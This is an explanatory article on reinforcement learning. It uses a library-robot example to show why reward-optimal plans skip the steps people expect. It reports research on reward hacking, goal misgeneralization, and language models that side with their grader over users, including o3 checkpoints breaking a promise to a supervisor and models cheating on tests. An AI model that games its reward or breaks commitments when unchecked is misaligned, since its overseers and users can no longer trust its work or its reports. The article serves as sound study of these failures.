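# Expected scripts and reward-optimal plans in reinforcement learning

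## What are expected scripts and reward-optimal plans?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program or a robot by scoring what it does. The learner, or agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and changes its behavior to increase the total. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls reinforcement learning the dominant technique for training AI agents. Whoever sets the task writes the scoring rule and usually leaves the agent to work out how to get a high score.

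People who set tasks have expectations about how the work will go, often based on scripts, the sequences of steps that people in a culture expect in a familiar activity. For example, someone borrowing a library book is expected to walk in, find the shelf, queue at the desk, have the loan recorded and leave. An expected plan is the sequence of actions that a particular person thinks an agent will follow, whether that person took it from a script or worked it out from the goal. A reward-optimal plan is a sequence of actions that earns the highest possible total score under the scoring rule as written. The two plans can differ, and when they do, training pushes the agent toward the reward-optimal one.

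### A library errand in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose someone sends a robot to the public library to fetch a book. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes any such task using three signals that pass between the agent and its environment. The state is the information the robot has at a given moment, such as where it is, whether it has the book, and whether anyone is ahead of it at the desk. The action is what it chooses to do next. The reward is a single number it receives after the action, along with the new state. A natural first attempt at a reward would be +1 when the robot delivers the book to the person who asked for it and 0 at every other step.

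Anything the robot cannot change at will counts as part of the environment, including the librarian, the doors, the robot's own motors and the calculation of the reward. The designer chooses how finely to divide the actions. "Go to the desk" could be one action or several thousand voltage adjustments, so the number of intermediate actions (those between the start of the task and its end state) depends partly on that choice.

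The task is a Markov decision process if the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened earlier. The probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s is written p(s′, r | s, a). The Markov condition is best read as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, a reward given on delivery cannot depend on whether anyone recorded the loan unless the state includes that information.

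A policy, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's training aims at a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from the present moment on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹, so when γ is below 1, an early delivery adds more to the return than a late one, and time spent in a queue lowers the return slightly.

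In a library where queues form by chance, "optimal" strictly describes a policy, and a reward-optimal plan is the route that an optimal policy produces on a given day. Several routes may be equally good. The task and the reward determine the optimum, and a real agent with limited training and computing power may never find it.

Sutton and Barto advise that rewards should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." They suggest putting knowledge about method elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy. This is sensible engineering, but it causes problems because a person who asks for a library book also has many views about how the agent should get it, and has probably never had to state them.

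### Scripts

The idea of a script comes from early work on getting computers to understand stories. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) used scripts for mundane situations and plans for novel ones. Schank defines a script in *Using Knowledge to Understand* as a causal chain describing the normal course of a familiar situation, in which each action creates the conditions for the next. In his example of a restaurant script, only eating the food and paying for it are crucial. The rest can vary. In a cafeteria, for instance, the customer orders by picking up the food.

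*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) reproduces an adapted version of Schank and Abelson's 1977 restaurant script, which lists the restaurant's props, roles, entry conditions and results. The results are that the customer is no longer hungry, the customer has less money, and the owner has more money. A person who says "get me some lunch" has named only the first result.

Where no script fits, a planner has to work from the goal. Schank sketched ways to get an object that somebody else controls, such as asking, giving a reason, bargaining, threatening, overpowering and stealing. Most of these depend on the owner, who must believe the reason, want what is offered, or fear the threat. Stealing requires only that the owner be absent or distracted. Schank's scheme rules it out through a separate condition, the planner's honesty, which doesn't affect whether the plan would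 work.

Bower and colleagues tested how far people share these routines by asking 161 Stanford undergraduates to list about twenty actions for one of five activities: attending a lecture, visiting a doctor, shopping for groceries, eating at a fancy restaurant, or getting up and off to school. The restaurant group mentioned actions 730 times, and only four of those mentions were of actions that no other student in the group named. Even for the doctor's visit, where agreement was weakest, only 36 of 528 mentions were unique to one student. When the researchers split each group in half and compared how often the halves mentioned each action, the correlations ranged from .80 to .88.

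These numbers are impressive, but the students were a homogeneous group, as Bower and colleagues point out. The wording of the request also mattered a great deal, because people who know the same routine don't always describe it unprompted. When the researchers first asked for a "completely common, boring story", the replies varied widely, and agreement appeared only once they asked for a list of typical actions.

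Readers also fill in the missing steps of a routine without noticing. In a later experiment, 18 students read short stories that left out many steps of a routine, and about twenty minutes later tried to recall the stories accurately. Of the actions they wrote down, 19% were steps of the routine that the story had never stated. The share rose to 31% when they had read two stories built on the same routine, such as a visit to the doctor and a visit to the dentist. If readers supply missing steps this freely, people giving instructions may well do the same, and take "fetch the book" to include stopping at the loan desk.

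### The expectation of efficiency

People can also predict behavior that no script covers, because they assume that an agent with a goal will take a sensible route to it. Infants already make this assumption at twelve months. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump over empty space than when it went straight across, even though they had never seen it take the straight path. Longer looking usually indicates a violated expectation. A control group had seen the same jump with the obstacle out of the way from the start, so the jump had never made sense as a means to the goal. These infants looked equally long at both endings.

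Gergely and his collaborator Csibra call the underlying rule the principle of rational action. Under this principle, observers expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. This expectation seems strong. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes infants of six to eight months who looked longer at an inefficient reach than at one that snaked around an obstacle in a way no human arm could.

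*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) presents a more general version. Observers assume that agents choose whatever gives the largest expected reward minus expected cost, and they reason backward from choices to preferences. Five-year-olds saw a puppet take crackers over cookies when both were equally near, but cookies when the cookies were closer. They concluded that the puppet preferred crackers. The rewards and costs are "expected" because observers allow for what the agent knows, so a detour makes sense if the agent has not heard about the shortcut. The theory describes how people think others act, and its proponents say it may be wrong about how others actually act.

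This looks much like reinforcement learning, but people may still fail to foresee what a reward-maximizing robot will do in a library. Libraries have many norms, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set aside cases where cultural norms are in play. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) have since argued in *The Institutional Stance* that people use a second intuitive theory for such settings, one that predicts behavior from roles and the rules attached to them. Some experiments suggest that role expectations work quickly. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger found that readers were more surprised by events that broke with a person's role, and more likely to misremember them.

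The typical expected plan is efficient within unstated rules. The person waiting for the book expects the robot to take the shortest route to the shelf and the shortest route to the desk, and then to stand in line.

### Four kinds of step

The steps of a script are there for different reasons, and the reasons matter more for a trained agent than the order does.

| Why the step is there | On the library errand | In the lists from Bower and colleagues |
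|---|---|---|
| The outcome physically requires it | Reach the shelf, grasp the book, carry it back | Pick out items (groceries) |
| A norm requires it | Queue at the desk, borrow the book and not just take it | Wait in line, pay the cashier (groceries) |
| It informs other people | Record the loan, so that staff know where the book is | Check in with the receptionist (doctor) |
| Habit | Look over the new arrivals on the way in | Read a magazine (doctor) |

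The boundary between norm and habit follows a distinction that Kim, Theriault and Young (2024) take from social psychology. Prescriptive norms are expectations about what people ought to do, and descriptive norms are expectations about what they usually do. Leaving the doctor's without paying is wrong, whereas not reading the magazines there only departs from what patients usually do and would hardly surprise anyone.

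How often people mention a step doesn't show what kind of step it is. Every example in the right-hand column is among the actions that Bower's students named most often, so a designer who copied the most popular steps into a specification would include reading a magazine as well as paying.

The same step can be physically required in one library and not in another. If the exit gate stays locked until the loan is recorded, a robot rewarded only for delivery will record it every time. Without the gate, the reasons to record the loan are a norm and the interests of the next reader, who will otherwise search the shelf for a book that the catalogue still lists as available. The wording of the outcome also matters. Changing "the book is in my hands" to "the book is in my hands and on my card" makes the loan a requirement. When the reward depends only on delivery and the library enforces nothing,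 the robot can be relied on to do only the physically required steps.

### Three kinds of gap

An agent can depart from the expected plan and still earn a high return in three quite different ways.

It may take a harmful shortcut, as when the robot takes the book from another reader's table or leaves without checking it out. Such shortcuts include reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

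It may do something odd but harmless, such as driving through the stacks in reverse. Observers notice, and nobody loses anything.

The robot may instead find a better method. It discovers a copy of the book on the returns trolley by the entrance, has it issued there, and never goes upstairs. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

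Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and move 37 on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. This seems right if they mean that nothing in the action sequence or the score marks the difference, since both agents found an unforeseen route to a high reward. The claim would be too strong if it included people who know what the task was for, since anyone who wanted a stack of blocks can see that there isn't one. The difficult cases are those where the people affected want different things. The unrecorded loan satisfies the requester but leaves the library missing a book, and a reward written by the requester will reflect only the requester's view.

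### Failure and goal misgeneralization

All of these gaps occur only when the agent does well by its reward. A robot that gets lost among the shelves or drops the book in a puddle may also surprise its owner, but it has failed, and the obvious remedy is more training or better hardware.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to recognize and, unlike reward hacking, can happen when the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as what happens when a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as desired. Suppose the requested book was always on the returns trolley during training. "Bring the requested book" and "bring the book on the trolley" would then earn the same reward, so training would not favor one goal over the other. If someone later requests an atlas when the trolley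 holds a cookbook, the robot may efficiently deliver the cookbook.

In their example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert that did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that instead, and kept following it even though it could observe its reward turning negative. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a better-known case from the video game CoinRun. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to head for the end. When the coin was elsewhere, they still cleared the obstacles competently but ignored the coin.

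These cases can usually be distinguished by score. The Lego arm collected plenty of reward under the rule as written, and the fault lay in the rule. The agent following the anti-expert lost reward, and the wording of the rule doesn't explain why. An agent that has merely failed also scores badly, but shows no sign of competently pursuing something else.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this more systematically in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and color, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments. In about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting, a single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage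 of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These are toy agents, and the percentages may not hold for larger ones. Still, the result is evidence against inferring an agent's goal from its most recent reward. *Math for AI safety* likewise treats it as an assumption that an agent trained on a reward will seek that reward once deployed.

Goal misgeneralization can also add steps. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user a question before answering, in one case "What's 6?"

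## Why does maximizing reward leave out steps people expect?

Some illustrative numbers help show why a robot on the library errand would skip the loan desk. Suppose the expected route has five steps (enter, find the book, queue, register the loan, leave) and the shortcut has three (enter, find the book, leave). The robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering the book on the last step of either route, and nobody stops it at the exit.

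| Reward rule | Return on the expected route | Return on the shortcut | Bonus needed before the robot registers the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for delivery, nothing else | 10 | 10 | Anything above 0 |
| The same, with a cost of 1 per step | 5 | 7 | More than 2 |
| The same, with a discount rate of 0.9 and no step cost | 6.56 | 8.1 | More than about 2.11 |

With a penalty of 1 per step, the two extra steps reduce the robot's total reward by 2, so a bonus for registering must exceed 2. With discounting, delivery on the fifth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, and delivery on the third step is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The bonus arrives on the fourth step and is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729, so it must exceed (8.1 − 6.56) / 0.729, or about 2.11.

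The two thresholds are close here by coincidence. Under a step cost, the threshold depends only on the number of extra steps. Under discounting, it equals the delivery reward times (1/0.9 − 0.9), so it grows with the delivery reward. If the designer raises that reward to 100 and changes nothing at the loan desk, the bonus must exceed 21.1.

Queues also vary. If the queue takes six steps instead of one, the expected route takes ten steps and, with a penalty of 1 per step, returns 0. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 3 for registering the loan. On a quiet day, registering the loan returns 8 and the shortcut returns 7, so the robot registers it. On a busy day, registering the loan returns only 3, so the robot takes the book without registering it. This policy is optimal under that reward, but anyone watching would find it erratic.

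### Indifference, haste and omission

In the first row of the table, both routes return 10. A reward for the end state gives the same credit to every route that reaches it, so it favors neither registering the loan nor skipping it. The robot's behavior will depend on its initial policy and on chance variation in training. If it started out following the library script, it may keep registering loans for a long time, but the reward doesn't prevent it from dropping the step later.

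Step costs and discounting push an agent to leave out steps that people expect. Designers have good reasons to include step costs and discounting, because without them a robot that wanders the library stacks for an hour earns as much reward as one that goes straight to the shelf. But both penalize time however it is spent, so an hour of queueing is penalized as much as an hour of wandering.

Omissions from the reward do the most damage, because an optimizer will sacrifice any amount of something the reward leaves out for any increase in reward. Suppose the nearest copy of the book is on another reader's table, and taking it saves the robot a few meters, worth 0.1. The robot's return rises from 7 to 7.1, whether the reader had finished with the book or was halfway down a page.

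Designers can also include a requirement in the reward but specify it incorrectly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) sorts such errors into three types by comparing the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward used to train the agent. In misweighting, the two rewards give the same considerations different relative weights. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, and a proxy could give acceleration too little weight. In the library example, a registration bonus of 1 would be the same kind of error, and leaving registration out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. An ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, as when the robot earns its bonus for standing at the desk. A scope error measures the right thing in too few places,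 for example by checking loans only at the main entrance of a library that also has a side door.

Much of the training of language-model agents (large language models that act through tools over many steps) has the same structure as the library errand. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that widely used public environments compute the reward from the end of the episode, by running tests on the final code, comparing a database with its goal state, or checking an answer. These checks cannot detect whether the agent met requirements about how it reached the end state, and many requirements of real work are of this kind. The paper proposes scoring each requirement separately, using evidence that the agent cannot write, and giving a reward of 1 only if every requirement is met. In the library, delivery would count only if the loan system's own log showed the loan. With a step penalty,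 the shortcut would then have a return of −3, and no bonus would need tuning. This works only for requirements that somebody has thought to write down, so it still does not protect the reader at the table.

### The plan the agent actually learns

The arithmetic above describes the optimal plan, but what an agent learns also depends on what it has tried. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which policies the reward ever evaluates. A robot that has always queued has never received the higher return for walking out, so training can't reinforce walking out until the robot tries it.

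Even after the agent stumbles on a shortcut, its spread depends on how often the agent already takes it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies language models trained with automatically checkable rewards, derives a rule for how one training update changes the probability of an action sequence τ in response to a prompt Q. Without its noise terms, the rule is

Δπ(τ|Q) = η · π(τ|Q) · f

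Here η is the learning rate and f measures how strongly the rewards from current attempts push that sequence up or down. Because π(τ|Q) also appears on the right, the change in a sequence's probability is proportional to its current probability, so a high-reward but rare sequence gains very little at each update. The rule has the form of a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses them to argue that a model's properties before reinforcement learning matter for what it learns.

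Suppose the library robot at first takes the shortcut on one errand in a thousand, and each round of training raises the odds of the shortcut by 2%. After 100 rounds, the robot still takes it on fewer than 1% of errands. The share is about 9% after 230 rounds, half after 350, and over 90% after 470. The reward and the rate of learning stay the same throughout. Someone who saw the robot register nearly every loan early in training would learn little about what it would do later.

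If the robot starts out taking the shortcut on one errand in a million, the same formula gives a halfway point of about 700 rounds. In practice, the robot will probably never get there. With 100 errands per round, it has 70,000 chances in 700 rounds, and the probability that it takes the shortcut even once is about 7%. So training can settle on a mediocre shortcut while a very good one stays undiscovered, and the resulting plan can be well short of optimal.

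*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Regret is the return that an agent loses by not acting optimally. For example, if each step has a reward of −1, a robot that registers the loan has a regret of 2. The paper measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the regret function. In a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, training proceeded in stages, with regret dropping sharply at certain points while the coefficient rose.

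With the bonus of 3, always registering is a simple policy, while checking the queue before deciding is more complex and earns more. If the theory carries over to the library, a robot could register every loan for much of its training and then quite suddenly begin to skip the desk on busy days. A gridworld is weak evidence for that, but slow pressure can also produce a fast change under the replicator arithmetic.

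### More capable agents

A small gain in skill can cause a similar jump in the best plan. Suppose the exit now has a guard, and the robot has probability p of getting past with an unregistered book. If the guard stops it, the robot has spent three steps and earned nothing. The shortcut then returns 10p − 3 on average, which beats the expected route's 5 only when p is above 0.8. The best plan therefore switches from queuing to taking the shortcut when the robot's success rate rises from 79% to 81%.

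In 2022, Pan and colleagues looked for such reversals by building nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments, training agents on each proxy, and scoring the agents on the true reward. With some of the proxies, behavior shifted suddenly and qualitatively as model capacity increased, a change they called a "phase transition". These agents were small by current standards, but the experiment showed that a reward that worked acceptably for weak agents could fail abruptly for stronger ones.

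*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) brings together newer evidence from language models. It cites the testing organization METR, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had run on the same agent software. This result covers only one model, and the detected rate depends partly on the detector. The paper gives three reasons to expect more of this behavior. Developers are doing far more reinforcement learning than before. Models that understand their own situation better can more easily work out what gets a high score, even with no increase in training. Standard alignment training may also not be enough to prevent the behavior.

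### Which strategies spread

A language model may train on thousands of different tasks, so it gets little practice with a shortcut that works on only one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on a range of training setups and models.

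One strategy that might spread is to seek reward directly, by working out what the scoring process checks and then satisfying it. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes this strategy more likely to emerge. In the model, the agent attempts each task either by reasoning about reward or by a local method that doesn't. Each approach has its own skill level, which improves faster the more the agent uses it, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more effective and the local method doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up.

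When an agent trains in many environments, some of what it learns in one carries over to the others. If reasoning about reward carries over at least as well as methods suited to a particular environment, and gives better results on average at the start, then adding environments makes reasoning about reward more likely to dominate. This holds even if the agent rarely reasons that way at first, though the rarer it is, the more varied the environments need to be. For example, a robot trained in one library might learn that the side door is unguarded, which doesn't help it at a post office. Learning to find out what is checked at the exit would help in both places.

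The post acknowledges that its model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and assumes, probably falsely, that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an agent that also reasons about reward. A reader's comment below the post raises a more interesting problem: arithmetic also generalizes well, and it is not reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks favors any skill that carries over between them, which could include working out what the person giving the task wants. That habit earns as much as reward-seeking when the reward matches the person's wishes, but less when an expected step takes extra time or effort and nobody checks it, so gaps in the reward could lead training to favor reward-seeking.

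### Learning the route or learning the grader

Two robots may both walk out without registering the book, one because it has acquired the habit of entering, finding the book and leaving, and the other because it has learned to do whatever the people scoring its deliveries check. Nobody can tell them apart until something changes, such as a notice announcing that scorers will look for a loan record. The first robot then still walks out, while the second joins the queue to register the book.

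Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, built an experiment on this idea. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. To change those beliefs, they trained the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as though some claim about the grader were true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized it as a test. The documents described only what the grader rewards, not how AI models behave, because the model could have imitated any behavior they described.

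Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader was uninformative, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may reasonably conclude that users like it too. In one early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a coding style, reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with somebody else. They made two copies of a model. One copy read that the grader prefers a feature f (double quotation marks, say) and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, the measure is

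Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users oppose it) − logit R(grader opposes f, users prefer it)

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0 or 1. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

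They then applied it to checkpoints saved at successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users and against the leadership as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences changed less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to any document they read.

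In another test, closer to the problem of skipped steps, the model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. The rates for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

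The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded completion, but it had done so about as often before reading any documents. When it was told that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. Whether this model kept its promise depended largely on whether it thought doing so would score well.

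Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack by cheating on tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This makes the obvious fix less reliable. If a robot skips the loan desk, the designer can add a check for the loan record and train it again. The robot with the habit will learn to register loans as a new habit, and the robot that follows the scorers will also register them. But the second robot may have learned only that this step is now checked, and it has no more reason than before to perform steps that nobody checks. Both robots earn full reward in the new training, so it cannot correct the difference between them. Højmark and colleagues make the same argument about adding more varied training examples.

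It is unclear how general the o3 result is. It concerns coding tasks, and the checkpoints never went through the safety training that a released model receives. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two results could both be right, since the models were trained differently and the toy model in *Physics of RL* gives reason to expect differences between training runs. But the Olmo result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

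## What happens when intermediate steps are rewarded?

A natural way to stop the library robot from skipping the loan desk is to reward it for registering the loan, but it may then register the same loan repeatedly. With a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 3 for registering the loan, the expected route has a return of 8 and the shortcut 7, provided the robot registers the loan only once. Suppose the desk also accepts returned books, and nobody else is waiting. The robot can hand the book back in one step and register it again in the next, for a penalty of 2 and a bonus of 3, so each loop adds 1 to its return. A robot that loops fifty times before leaving has a return of 58 and delivers the book 100 steps later.

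Whether discounting prevents this depends on the discount rate. Once the robot has registered the book, leaving is worth 9 (the delivery reward minus the penalty for one step). With a discount rate of 0.9, looping forever is worth about 4.2, so the robot leaves. At 0.95, looping is worth about 9.2, so it stays at the desk forever.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of teaching slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, which rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, receiving reward for half of each circle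 and no penalty for the other half.

Rewarding balance can also backfire. Slides from Brown University (2024) point out that the accumulated reward for staying upright may outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

### Bonuses that leave the best plan alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping reward that can't create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

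F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Their theorem says that this extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The reason is that almost all of the extra reward cancels. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on down the line. This is a telescoping sum. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains:

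return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

Every route from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. The equation holds for each run, so it also holds for averages over runs when chance plays a part. Klassen notes that it applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the ranking of policies by return doesn't change either.

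In the library example, the potential is 3 while the loan is registered and 0 otherwise, including after the errand ends, and rewards are not discounted. The robot gains 3 when it registers the loan but loses 3 when it returns the book or leaves the library. The table compares this bonus with two others, all with a penalty of 1 per step.

| Extra reward | Return on the expected route | Return on the shortcut | Change from each further loop at the desk |
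|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every time the robot registers the book | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Potential of 3 while the loan is registered | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 the first time only | 8 | 7 | −2 |

The potential removes the loop, but it also removes the robot's incentive to register the loan. No other potential would help, because the shortcut's return is 2 higher both before and after shaping. Shaping that is safe in the theorem's sense cannot make an agent follow a script that it would otherwise skip. It also cannot break a tie, so if both routes return 10 before shaping, their returns are still equal afterward. To make the robot register the loan, the designer has to add a reward that changes which plan is best.

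The condition on the end of the task matters. If the designer lets the robot keep the 3 when it leaves with a registered book, the expression still looks like a difference of potentials, but its last term is no longer zero and the expected route returns 8 again. The designer has changed the task, perhaps without meaning to.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the optimum in at least one environment. So no bonus that enforces a script can be guaranteed to preserve the optimum in every environment.

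Potentials can speed up learning. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent has to reach the opposite corner and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 estimates the number of steps still needed, and the negative of that estimate is a sensible potential. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. Müller and Kudenko add that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, and that shifting the potential by a constant can increase the benefit.

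The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a robot partway through training may be far from optimal. A potential that favors the desk could therefore lead the robot to register loans for some time. But good shaping helps the robot find the best plan sooner, and here that plan is the shortcut.

### Why order needs memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two roles for reward, following earlier work by Sorg. Reward can define the task or supply "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Potential-based shaping only supplies bread crumbs, whereas a registration bonus large enough to change the robot's route redefines the task, which raises the question of whether a reward can express the task the designer has in mind.

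The designer wants the last row of the table, but it requires the reward to differ between a first registration and a second. A standard reward is Markov, so it can depend on the past only through the state. If the state records only where the robot is and whether the book is currently on loan, a robot registering the book for the first time is in the same state as one registering it for the tenth, so both must receive the same reward.

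Abel and colleagues studied this limit through a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice might think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob could take. They proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can capture. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

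To see why, suppose the library has a north door and a south door, and it asks visitors to leave by the door they came in by. The robot picks a door on the way in and again on the way out, but its state at the desk doesn't record which door it came in by. Write the rewards for entering as N and S, and for leaving as n and s. The two acceptable routes earn N + n and S + s, and the two unacceptable ones earn N + s and S + n. Both pairs have the same total, N + n + S + s, so if both acceptable routes earn the highest possible return, both unacceptable routes must earn it too. The smallest interesting example in the paper has the same structure, with two states, two actions and the requirement that the agent use each action in exactly one state.

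Social scripts often allow several ways of running an errand but not every mixture of them. A customer can pay at the counter and then eat, or eat and then pay at the table, but cannot skip paying at the counter on the grounds that other people pay later.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the environments are tiny and the tasks random, we can't infer much about libraries from the percentages, but the failures are not confined to contrived cases.

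Some of the counterexamples matter more than others. One of them, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits, requires the reward to separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. A designer can usually accept a reward that fails to do this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) observes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples for each kind of task but no general condition for when a task is expressible.

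When a particular environment is finite and fully known, though, the algorithms in the paper either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. They express the task as a set of linear inequalities, which require each acceptable policy to have a higher return than policies that differ from it by one action.

A task can be expressible with a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who has tuned one reward for the central library and another for the branch library may be unable to merge them.

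### Keeping track of progress

The remedy is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. Ng and colleagues had already done this in 1999, using a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. Klassen explains that they expanded the state to record which flags the agent had collected.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method. A reward machine is a diagram of stages connected by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with an event, such as "the agent has picked up the coffee", and a reward. When the event happens, the machine moves along the arrow and issues the reward. In one example, the agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in the first stage and moves to the second when the agent gets the coffee. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 in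 the second stage and nothing in the first. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

A machine for the library errand needs three stages: no book yet, book in hand but not registered, and book registered. Moving from the second stage to the third earns a bonus of 3. The machine cannot go back to an earlier stage, so returning the book and registering it again earns nothing more. The designer could also drop the bonus and reward delivery only if the robot leaves while the machine is in the third stage, which would in effect require a loan record.

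The reward now depends on the past, but it is Markov again over pairs of an environment state and a machine stage, so ordinary learning algorithms work on these pairs without modification. The agent has to observe the stage as well, because otherwise it couldn't know whether to find the desk or the exit next.

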